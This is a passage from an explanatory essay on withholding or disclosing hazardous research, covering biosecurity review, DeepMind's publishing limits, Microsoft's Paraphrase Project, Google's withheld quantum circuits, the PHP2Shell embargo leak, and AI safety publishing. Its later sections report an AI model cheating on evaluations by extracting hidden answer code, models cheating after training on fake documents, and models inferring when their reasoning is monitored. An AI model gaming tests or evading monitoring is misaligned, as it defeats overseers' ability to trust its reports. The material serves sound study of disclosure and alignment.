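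The policy had not fully taken effect by late 2026. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, which puts the deadline at either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Universities have until the later date to set up their own review committees. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still showed NIH's requirements as pending and the flagged projects as paused. The temporary suspension of 2025 has therefore lasted longer than the government planned, and the permanent system has not yet been tested.

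Under the policy, a university that receives federal life-science funds must report dangerous work even when others pay for it, but a company with no federal funds is only encouraged to follow similar procedures. Requiring such companies to follow them would take new legislation.

British funders started earlier. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how they have reviewed grant applications for possible misuse since 2005, six years before the H5N1 papers reached a journal. Other countries are closer to the United States on laboratory precautions. GAO found that guidance in Australia, Canada and China matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents. But such guidance is mainly meant to keep germs inside laboratories, and it does not settle what scientists may publish.

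### AI conferences and company reviewers

AI research has no equivalent of the American biology board for deciding what researchers may publish. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. The next year it replaced the statement with questions in a checklist. Either form can make authors think about misuse, but they usually answer after finishing the research, and often after posting the paper online. Rejecting a paper that is already online takes away some prestige but doesn't withdraw the information.

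In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, made six recommendations to get possible harms discussed earlier. Researchers should disclose possible harms and treat discussing them as normal. Research leaders should review those harms earlier in a project and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider them in peer review and send risky papers through a separate process. The advice fits the lesson of H5N1 well, but it was voluntary, and a company could follow most of it without showing outsiders its unpublished work.

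Companies make many of these decisions privately. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) faced a six-month embargo if the company considered them strategically sensitive.

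Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who told a newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and rivals built their own products on it. Google could therefore have a strong commercial reason to delay publishing a paper even if nobody there thought it was dangerous.

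### Safety reasons and business reasons

An AI company can present commercial secrecy as caution, like the vendor that asks our researcher to keep quiet "for safety". The best way to tell secrecy from real caution is to ask what harm the delay prevents and what would end it.

DeepMind's reported embargo looks mostly commercial on this test. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) describes it as an attempt to stop competitors from benefiting. A fixed six-month delay also makes more sense for protecting a business lead than for addressing a safety problem, since a dangerous method won't necessarily become safe in that time. Six months might be enough to repair a particular flaw, but then the company could end the delay once the repair was ready.

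Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind held back work that showed its own models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. It is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding a poor result on an ordinary test, but there could be a good one for delaying a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI would need time to fix them. If so, DeepMind should have told OpenAI promptly and published afterwards.

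Withholding information can also make a product harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A general account of a company's tests would seldom help an attacker much, but customers and regulators need it most when the model is released.

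Strict review may also make it harder for the company to keep staff. Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, found that DeepMind was losing staff to rivals, and its researchers suggest that the publishing rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. The evidence is only that the rules and the departures came at about the same time. Higher pay or more interesting work elsewhere could explain the departures equally well.

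Governments also mix security secrecy with commercial secrecy. The new American biology board must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but it will leave out confidential business information and anything that might endanger national security. Readers won't necessarily know which reason explains an omission. The board could easily fix this by labelling each omission as security or commercial.

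### How often review stops anything

Formal review rarely blocks a paper. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes in biology, including those over the rebuilt 1918 flu virus, the H5N1 papers and the horsepox synthesis, and in each the reviewers eventually favoured publication. Editors have usually asked for more detail about safety precautions and printed the paper in full, often with an editorial explaining its value.

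*One Study, Two Paths* reported in 2012 that, of 155 journals surveyed, only 7.7% (about 12) had a policy on dual-use research and 5.8% (about 9) had ever reviewed a dual-use paper. Government figures are scarcer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2026 that the US health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve higher-risk pathogens, but doesn't report the number more widely. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research* says the auditors want the department to publish that total and the outcomes of its reviews.

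These low rates may mean that hazards are rare. Most biology papers could not help anyone cause a disaster, and even the H5N1 board decided on a second look that it had overestimated the danger. But the rates may also be low because reviewers miss hazards. Journals without a policy may never ask whether a paper is hazardous, authors often don't recognise that their own work is dual-use, and GAO doubted that officials were seeing every proposal they should.

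The number of flagged papers doesn't show whether hazardous papers are rare or reviewers are missing them. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 papers and correctly flag two. They caught every hazardous paper if there were only two, but missed 95% of them if there were 40. The survey is weak evidence that hazards are being missed, because a journal that never looks for them will report none whether or not it has published any. But it doesn't show how many a careful search would find.

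Two reviewers working separately could give a better estimate of how many hazardous papers reviewers miss. Suppose one flags six papers, the other flags five, and three papers are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's six, and so probably found about half of all the hazardous papers, which puts the total at about ten. Together the reviewers found eight, so they probably missed about two. This estimate assumes that every flag is correct and that the reviewers don't tend to overlook the same kinds of hazard. If they do, the true number will be higher.

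The American policy allows a simpler check. Each year the new board may audit up to 25% of the cases in which scientists attested that their work was not dangerous. If it checked a random 1,000 of 4,000 such statements and found three mistakes, there would probably be about 12 in all. The government has promised an annual public report on the board's recommendations, but the policy doesn't require it to publish the audit results.

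## Releasing part of a finding

The American biosecurity board gave up on redacting the H5N1 papers partly because nobody could deliver the missing details to the scientists who needed them. Researchers now have several ways to release part of a finding, some borrowed from computer security, and often combine them.

| Method | What defenders and other scientists get | What an adversary still learns | How it fails |
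|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The conclusion, without some details | That the result exists, and roughly what is missing | Skilled readers fill the gap, or honest ones can't check the result |
| Delay | Everything, but later | Nothing at first | Somebody else finds it, or nobody uses the time |
| Coordinated disclosure | Full details for those who can repair the flaw, then for everyone | Nothing at first, then clues from the repair | Word leaks, or users install the repair slowly |
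| Staged release | A weaker version to study first | Whatever the weaker version shows | Others build the full version |
| Managed access | Full details for approved applicants | The public summary | An approved user leaks, or the gatekeeper turns away useful critics |
| Proof without details | Good reason to believe the result | That it can be done, and who knows how | The proof has a flaw, or others work out the method |

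### Redaction, delay and staged release

If the order-screening researcher redacts her test orders and the suppliers' names, readers will learn that the program has a gap and can press the vendor to close it, but they can't repeat her test. A skilled adversary may still work out the missing parts from the rest of the paper. She has to remove enough to prevent that, but each cut makes the result harder for honest readers to check.

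Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion if they don't know something is missing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, included a redaction statement in its August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Our researcher could follow this good example by writing: "I have left out the test orders and the suppliers' results because buyers could misuse them. The vendor has seen both. Readers can't check my failure rate without the test orders." The last sentence is the most useful because it shows readers which conclusion they have to take on trust.

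Delaying publication leaves no permanent gap in the scientific record, but it protects people only if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher privately tells whoever can repair the flaw, such as the vendor, and they agree on a publication date. This gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and stops it from keeping the flaw quiet forever.

A staged release starts with a weaker version and adds stronger ones if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists had released their own model of the same size, so OpenAI no longer controlled when people could get a model that large. The stages did give researchers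 some months to study the smaller versions. GPT-2 looks harmless compared with the models anyone can download today, but in 2019 nobody could be sure that it was.

### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project combined a private warning, a delay and managed access. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and germs. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this safeguard. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann had AI rewrite a known toxin in many ways. They then asked DNA companies to test their software on the new versions, and it flagged almost none of them.

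The team had prepared the study for a workshop that October. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* recounts that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper at the workshop and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it. The team then spent ten months working confidentially with the screening companies and other partners to develop tests and fixes.

Jake Beal, whose group makes one of the screening programs, asked early on, "Who can we safely tell?" Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that the team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to include. Telling such people adds little danger because it saves them almost no time. But the rule doesn't consider whether they are trustworthy or able to help. It would exclude a small DNA company with no AI specialists,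 which might need the warning most.

The repaired software caught almost all of the potentially dangerous designs. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic or how great the original danger was, but finding out would have meant making new toxins.

Once the repairs were in use, the team spent weeks asking government agencies and biosecurity experts what to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some urged full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some urged restraint. The journal *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating it. Editors had faced the same conflict over the H5N1 papers.

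The team wrote a paper that anyone could read and put the sensitive material elsewhere. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.

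IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme permanently. Without such provisions, a dataset could stay restricted because the only person with authority to release it had retired.

The H5N1 board lacked this option, and here a repair was already in place. An adversary who reads the public paper still learns that AI-rewritten toxins once passed the checks, and may look for a company that hasn't installed the repair. That is an idea hazard, but the repair makes the idea much less useful than it would have been in 2023.

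### Who may check the work

Managed access also changes who can find mistakes. Under ordinary publication, a doctoral student can test a famous team's claim without asking permission, even in a country where the gatekeepers know nobody. Under the IBBIS scheme, the student has to apply first, and the secrecy agreement may make it hard to explain in public any error the student finds.

IBBIS decides who may check the work, but it also helped to produce it. One of its staff contributed to the Paraphrase Project, and the endowment came from Microsoft. There is no sign that IBBIS has turned away a critic, but its role would be less worrying if rejected applicants could appeal to somebody with no connection to the paper.

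Even a fair-minded committee will probably favour insiders, because a well-known university makes an applicant's story easier to verify. Suppose 200 honest researchers apply, half from famous institutions and half from elsewhere, and the committee approves 95 of the first group and 60 of the second. Of the 45 people it wrongly refuses, 40 are outsiders. The committee would have trouble noticing this mistake, since the people it refuses can't publish the checks they would have done. It could publish how many applicants of each kind it accepts, to look for a pattern.

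Designing a separate scheme for each paper would also be slow. A 2026 proposal called Biosecurity Data Levels would set shared rules for biological data, similar to the biosafety levels laboratories already follow for germs. Most data would stay open, and restrictions would tighten as the data became more useful for training AI models with dangerous abilities. Somebody would still have to decide which level applies and who counts as a legitimate user.

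### Google's withheld circuits

Managed access gives at least some outsiders the details, but in March 2026 Google tried to convince readers of a result without showing the details to any of them. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies and much web traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography, though nobody has built one yet.

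Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, found a way to carry out such an attack with about a tenth of the computing resources. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack would take, but this time he met resistance. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he puts the chance that the necessary computers arrive within years at between 10% and 50%. If they arrive that soon, some companies won't have replaced their cryptography in time, and publication might help attackers more than defenders.

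In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) compromised by publishing an estimate of the computing resources needed to break a key but withholding the circuits, which are the step-by-step designs for the calculation. The estimate is that fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) could break a key within minutes, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They argue that defenders who overestimate the resources needed may adopt a "wait-and-see" attitude. They also note that ordinary software embargoes last only a few months but can last longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and replacing the cryptography of an entire currency is very hard.

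In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) point out that an unsupported claim that somebody can break a cryptocurrency could itself do damage, because the currency's value depends partly on public confidence. Google therefore backed its estimate with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

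Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs the total, 5. Readers can use the proof to verify that the program ran and got 5, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit. The program ran it on 9,024 test inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources it used. The program generated the tests from the circuit, which made it hard for the team to pick easy ones. A circuit that gave a wrong answer on one input in 1,000 would have had about a one-in-8,000 chance of passing every test. The proof covered the step of the attack that uses the most resources, and known methods gave the resources needed for the rest. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed two facts about the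 design, but considered neither surprising.

### A forged proof

Two weeks later Trail of Bits, a computer security company, published a proof that beat Google's on every measure. It appeared to show a circuit that used none of the operations that take up most of the resources in an attack, whereas Google's circuits needed more than two million. The company had forged the proof by finding mistakes in Google's checking program and building an input that made the program undercount. Anyone using the original checker would have accepted the proof as genuine.

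Google repaired the program, and the forgery didn't affect Google's scientific claims. But a less scrupulous group could have used the same trick to announce a false breakthrough and frighten the owners of a currency. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. Readers had to trust the people who wrote the checking software instead of trusting Google's physicists about the circuit.

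Trail of Bits could find the mistakes because Google had published the checker with clear instructions. So outsiders thoroughly examined the open part of the disclosure within two weeks, but they couldn't look for mistakes or improvements in the circuits. The company also argues that a proof can't replace later disclosure of the details, which defenders use in their own work. It says the usual advice for ordinary software flaws is to publish 30 days after a fix becomes available.

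### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the computationally demanding operations. He released the full design and the code, following the field's earlier practice of making results reproducible.

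Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained why the secret had been so easy to work out. The part of the attack that takes the most computation is a kind of multiplication, which a harmless quantum algorithm also uses. Months before the announcement, Gidney's team had published a better way to do that multiplication in a paper on the harmless algorithm. Anyone who read the team's earlier papers could have applied that method to the attack, as Schrottenloher did.

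Gidney writes, "To keep one secret, you have to keep another." It is easy to underestimate how much else a team would have to withhold. Suppose a technique helps with ten problems and only one of them is dangerous. To protect the dangerous result, a team has to withhold the technique from the other nine, or publish those papers without their best part. It may have to do this before it knows the dangerous use exists. The Google team would have had to suppress useful, harmless work, and it still couldn't have stopped somebody else from inventing the same multiplication method.

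Gidney gives three further reasons to expect this kind of secrecy to fail:

- Announcing a hidden solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.
- People find a problem easier once they know that it has a solution.
- A proof identifies who knows the secret, and therefore whom to threaten. He considers this a serious danger in a world where the computers already exist.

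The first two are an attention hazard and an idea hazard, and Google created both just by announcing the result. Its estimate especially helped rivals because it gave them an exact target. Schrottenloher could compare each version of his design with Google's figures.

Publicity did bring in more people. Gidney says that Google's paper led directly to a public challenge to improve such circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to shrink the most computationally demanding step. Entries were scored by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of demanding operations, and by 26 July the best score was less than half of Google's. The contest's rules made the task slightly different from Google's, but a version adapted to the full attack still scored well below Google's circuits. Justin Drake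 of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both papers, so he worked on Google's secret design and then helped run an open search for better ones.

Gidney now thinks the benefits of the zero-knowledge approach are "negligible" and that "we should just publish openly". He was speaking for himself, and the paper he co-wrote had argued for the opposite policy two months earlier. His argument is strong for this result. Google itself plans to finish replacing its vulnerable cryptography in 2029, so a two-month delay helped defenders very little, and they had a less useful paper in the meantime.

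The case for releasing only part of a finding is weaker as a general rule. The team had already published the main idea, so the experiment couldn't show how long the method would have stayed secret otherwise. Most of Gidney's objections are also to the announcement itself, and full publication would have revealed the method too. A vaguer estimate might have warned defenders without giving rivals such a precise target, though sceptics would have found it easier to dismiss. We also can't tell how soon somebody would have found the same circuits if Google had said nothing.

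### The PHP leak

Google could keep its circuits within a small team because nobody else needed to see them to prepare a defence. But when widely used software has a flaw, many companies have to prepare repairs before the public hears about it. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, had two such flaws in October 2026, either of which could let a stranger take control of a server.

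According to PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the underlying problem in 2024, but nobody then knew a practical way to attack it. Every possible repair had drawbacks. In a reversal of the unilateralist's curse, the security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions.

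On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so the two discoveries may not have been entirely independent, but they suggested that others could find the flaw too. The Foundation made the repair its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

| Date in October | What happened |
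|---|---|
| 16th | Chainguard, a software security company, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night with AI |
| 17th | Somebody attempts an attack |
| 20th | The flaws' reference numbers and screenshots spread online, and PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| 21st, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes repaired versions |
| 21st, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the official repair |

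Chainguard's discovery on the 16th is the clearest example of how little an attacker may need. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarises the account of the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. He says that one of the original researchers mentioned an upcoming announcement, and that Chainguard then gave an AI model a basic instruction to look for serious flaws in PHP. The model found the same flaw overnight, and Chainguard received the full details only the next day. An attacker who heard the same hint could have tried the same thing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the repair.

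Close to 100 vendors knew about the embargo, the agreement to stay silent until the release, so a leak was likely even if each vendor was very reliable. But one of the leaks came from a forum user who had never agreed to the embargo. They posted the reference numbers to warn other website operators, and later apologised, saying they hadn't known about any embargo (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). An embargo can bind only people who know about it. Screenshots of an attack tool also spread that day, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

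The leak helped attackers more than defenders, because attackers needed only to know that PHP was worth searching, while website owners needed the right instructions, which were still secret. Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the rumours were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details. The most widely repeated temporary fix applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the articles he read mentioned the first measure that PHP's own advisory recommended for the other.

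### When to break an embargo

Chainguard released its repaired versions more than six hours before the official release. Attackers could work backwards from these versions to the flaw while other vendors were still preparing theirs. Lorenc said Chainguard released early because the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and other companies had reported attacks. He also said the rules for coordinated disclosure allow early release when attacks have begun.

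Nils Adermann, a member of the PHP Foundation's board, denied that anyone had confirmed a working attack. He said that people had been probing and trying, and that Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team. Lorenc says he told the group at once, and neither man has said exactly who heard what. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that if attempts are enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because somebody is always trying.

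Barnes is probably right about this case, since Chainguard gained only six hours and left other vendors exposed. But it is much less clear that waiting protects anyone once a flaw is public knowledge and AI can find it overnight. The two sides also applied different tests, with Lorenc counting reported attacks and Adermann only successful ones. The group could have agreed in advance whether a reported attack was enough to end the embargo, and who would decide. Instead, one of nearly 100 vendors acted on its own reading of the rules, and its decision affected all the others.

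The embargo also gave only some people time to prepare. According to InfoQ, operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Including many of those operators in the embargo would have made a leak even more likely, but the vendors who knew could have prepared simpler instructions for them.

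The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the release and that many servers still ran outdated versions. Yet by late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* had found no large wave of successful attacks. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The limited damage can't settle that question, because the alarm led people to install the patch.

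Withholding details may have helped too. Adrian Sanabria, who was following the flaws, wrote a week after the release that every public attack program he knew of failed. Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working ones and had kept them private. This did little harm to defenders, who could install the fix without seeing an attack. Google's secrecy was harder to justify, because it kept other scientists from a design they wanted to study and provided no fix for vulnerable systems.

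The order-screening researcher should therefore find out who has to act for a repair to work. If the vendor can correct its program centrally, she needs to tell only the vendor. If 300 suppliers each have to install the correction and she warns them all in advance, the chance that they all keep quiet is only about 5%, even if each one is 99% likely to do so. It would be safer to warn the vendor alone and tell the suppliers when the repair is ready. In the meantime, she and the vendor should test a temporary measure and describe it in a short notice, so that if word leaks early, the suppliers get correct instructions the same day.

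## Openness and caution in AI safety research

The order-screening researcher can at least distinguish the people who would repair the flaw from those who would exploit it. AI safety researchers often can't, because the same company may use a finding both to make its systems safer and to make them more powerful. Published safety research can also show people how to get around a safeguard, and it adds to the text that developers use to train later models. People who want AI to be safe therefore disagree about how much of their work to publish.

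### Capability spillover

Capability spillover occurs when research meant to make AI safer also helps make it more powerful. The best-documented cases come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of an AI model do. Researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In December 2022, another team presented a model design called H3 and said the work on induction heads had inspired it.

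*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post, explains the advantage of H3 over attention, the method most language models use. The computation attention needs grows with the square of a text's length, while H3's grows only a little faster than the length itself. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention needs about 100 times as much computation and H3 about 13 times as much. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and also drew on the induction-heads research.

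It is less clear that either design made the best AI systems more powerful. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied to the post that, as far as he knew, no advance inspired by interpretability had lasted once developers built larger models. He added that this was limited reassurance, because few new designs last anyway, so each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more favourable account of the field's practical effects, and credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". But it counts informal analysis as interpretability, including work by people who may only have wanted better models, so it is good evidence that understanding a model helps people improve it, but weaker evidence that safety research has done so.

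Training from human feedback had a much larger effect. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, but it also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper wrote that the method was "currently changing the world" and that people were already arguing over whether it had done more good than harm. The answer depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers' work. Companies wanted assistants that follow instructions and would probably have found a way to train them eventually, but nobody knows how much sooner that work allowed them to do it.

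Safety methods can also make a model slightly worse at other tasks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added stories about well-behaved AI systems to their models' training text. The models' average score on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. When OpenAI tried a similar method on a stronger model, it found no significant difference in ability. These results show whether a safer model is itself more capable, but they can't measure H3 spillover, in which an idea from safety research improves somebody else's model.

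Marius Hobbhahn and Chan argue in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that the small number of documented cases may also reflect how little interpretability has achieved so far. They expect better tools to be more useful for both safety and capabilities, so the field's past harmlessness is a poor guide to the effects of a breakthrough.

### Showing how to defeat a safeguard

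When researchers publish a safety test, they also tell developers what to train for. A company could train its model to pass a public test for deception and end up with a model that avoids only the kinds of deception in the test. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

Suppose researchers know of 50 kinds of deceptive behaviour, publish tests for 40 and keep tests for the other 10 private. A developer trains two models until both pass all 40 published tests. If one model also passes the private tests and the other fails eight of them, the second has probably learned to pass the published tests rather than to be honest. If the researchers had published all 50 tests, the developer could have trained both models to pass every one, and the results would not have shown this difference.

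AI systems may use this information too. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A model that searches for answers this way would find them more easily on a public website. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussion of how to monitor a model's written reasoning could help later models infer when somebody is watching.

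Keeping test questions private restricts other researchers less than keeping the whole method private, since they can still criticise the method and write their own questions. But they have to trust the original team's results on the hidden questions.

### Whether models imitate what people write about them

Developers first train a language model to predict a large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off. If the model is then told it is an AI assistant, it may predict that an AI assistant would behave this way, and do so. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, described this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). If he is right, a paper warning about misaligned AI could make misalignment slightly more likely, even if nobody misuses it.

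Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team replaced most documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the total, with other text. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of their training. AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's invented documents and good actions in the other's.

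The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a harmful action and an acceptable one. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, situations like those in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
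|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The clearest result is that good examples help. The last column is the better test, because those models had not read a story about nearly the same choice. There, millions of extra documents about badly behaved AI made no difference. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices by 18 points, but the filter took out neutral and favourable discussion along with the warnings, so we can't tell which mattered.

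After pretraining, developers use further examples and rewards to shape a model's behaviour, which is called post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same kind of post-training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

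The experiment has several limits. The models were far weaker than the best current ones, and the team could afford only one training run for each condition. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting. The post-training also targeted ordinary misuse more than deception or power-seeking.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On five of seven conversation tests, the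 model trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the documents made no significant difference on average.

OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of these documents, and more might have had a larger effect. But Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from about 500 million tokens added near the end of training, so the amount is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The tests probably matter more. In conversation, both of OpenAI's story-trained models did at least as well as the one trained without stories, which suggests that any discussion of good and bad AI behaviour may help a model learn the difference.

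Other experiments show a similar pattern. In one, described in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, Anthropic trained its model Claude on fake documents. Claude was more likely to cheat on a difficult task if the documents had described it as a habitual cheat, but post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to predict which post-training examples would cause misbehaviour. Removing those examples usually improved a model's multiple-choice answers but did not clearly help in open conversation.

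The AI Futures Project has a stake in the question because it wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. Tice's team based one of its test questions on a passage from the scenario. The group argues that post-training shapes behaviour more than pretraining does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". The second argument is strong for an individual author. A 10,000-word paper contains roughly 13,000 tokens, about one part in 400,000 of the documents that Tice's team added. Even those documents had a small effect when they described bad behaviour.

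One reader replied to the group that a model may revert to acting like characters in its training data in situations that post-training didn't cover. That is plausible, and such situations are the hardest to test. Even so, the evidence gives researchers little reason to stop writing about misaligned AI, especially when developers can change the training data without asking anyone to keep quiet.

### Filtering and marker strings

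Developers can filter training text with a blocklist, a set of words and phrases, by discarding any document that contains one of them. Tice and colleagues used one blocklist for general discussion of AI and another for sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Blocklists take little compute but are crude, because they match words regardless of whether a document warns against something or recommends it.

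Filtering also helped less than adding good examples. In many of the added documents, an AI system considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas filtered text may never show anyone facing such a choice. A developer could add good examples and remove only the most sensitive material, such as detailed accounts of how it monitors its models.

An author can make a document easier to filter out of training data by adding a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that is very unlikely to appear elsewhere by chance. A developer who agrees to leave out marked documents can search for the string. If a model can reproduce it, the developer probably trained on at least one marked document.

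Marker strings let people read everything, which is a great advantage over silence. But they work only if developers look for them, and only on text that contains them. If 30 news articles summarise a marked paper without copying the string, a filter will remove the paper and keep all 30 summaries. Website owners can also ask automated programs not to collect their pages, or limit how quickly anyone can download them, though a commenter on Turner's post points out that none of these methods is foolproof.

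None of this affects what an AI system reads after training. An agent that can browse the web may find a paper on how its developer monitors it, even if the developer removed the paper from the training text. Managed access protects such information better than a marker does.

### MIRI's silence by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that turned to alignment around 2003, announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific expected benefit to safety. This policy was much broader than Conjecture's later one, which covered only information that might speed up AI progress.

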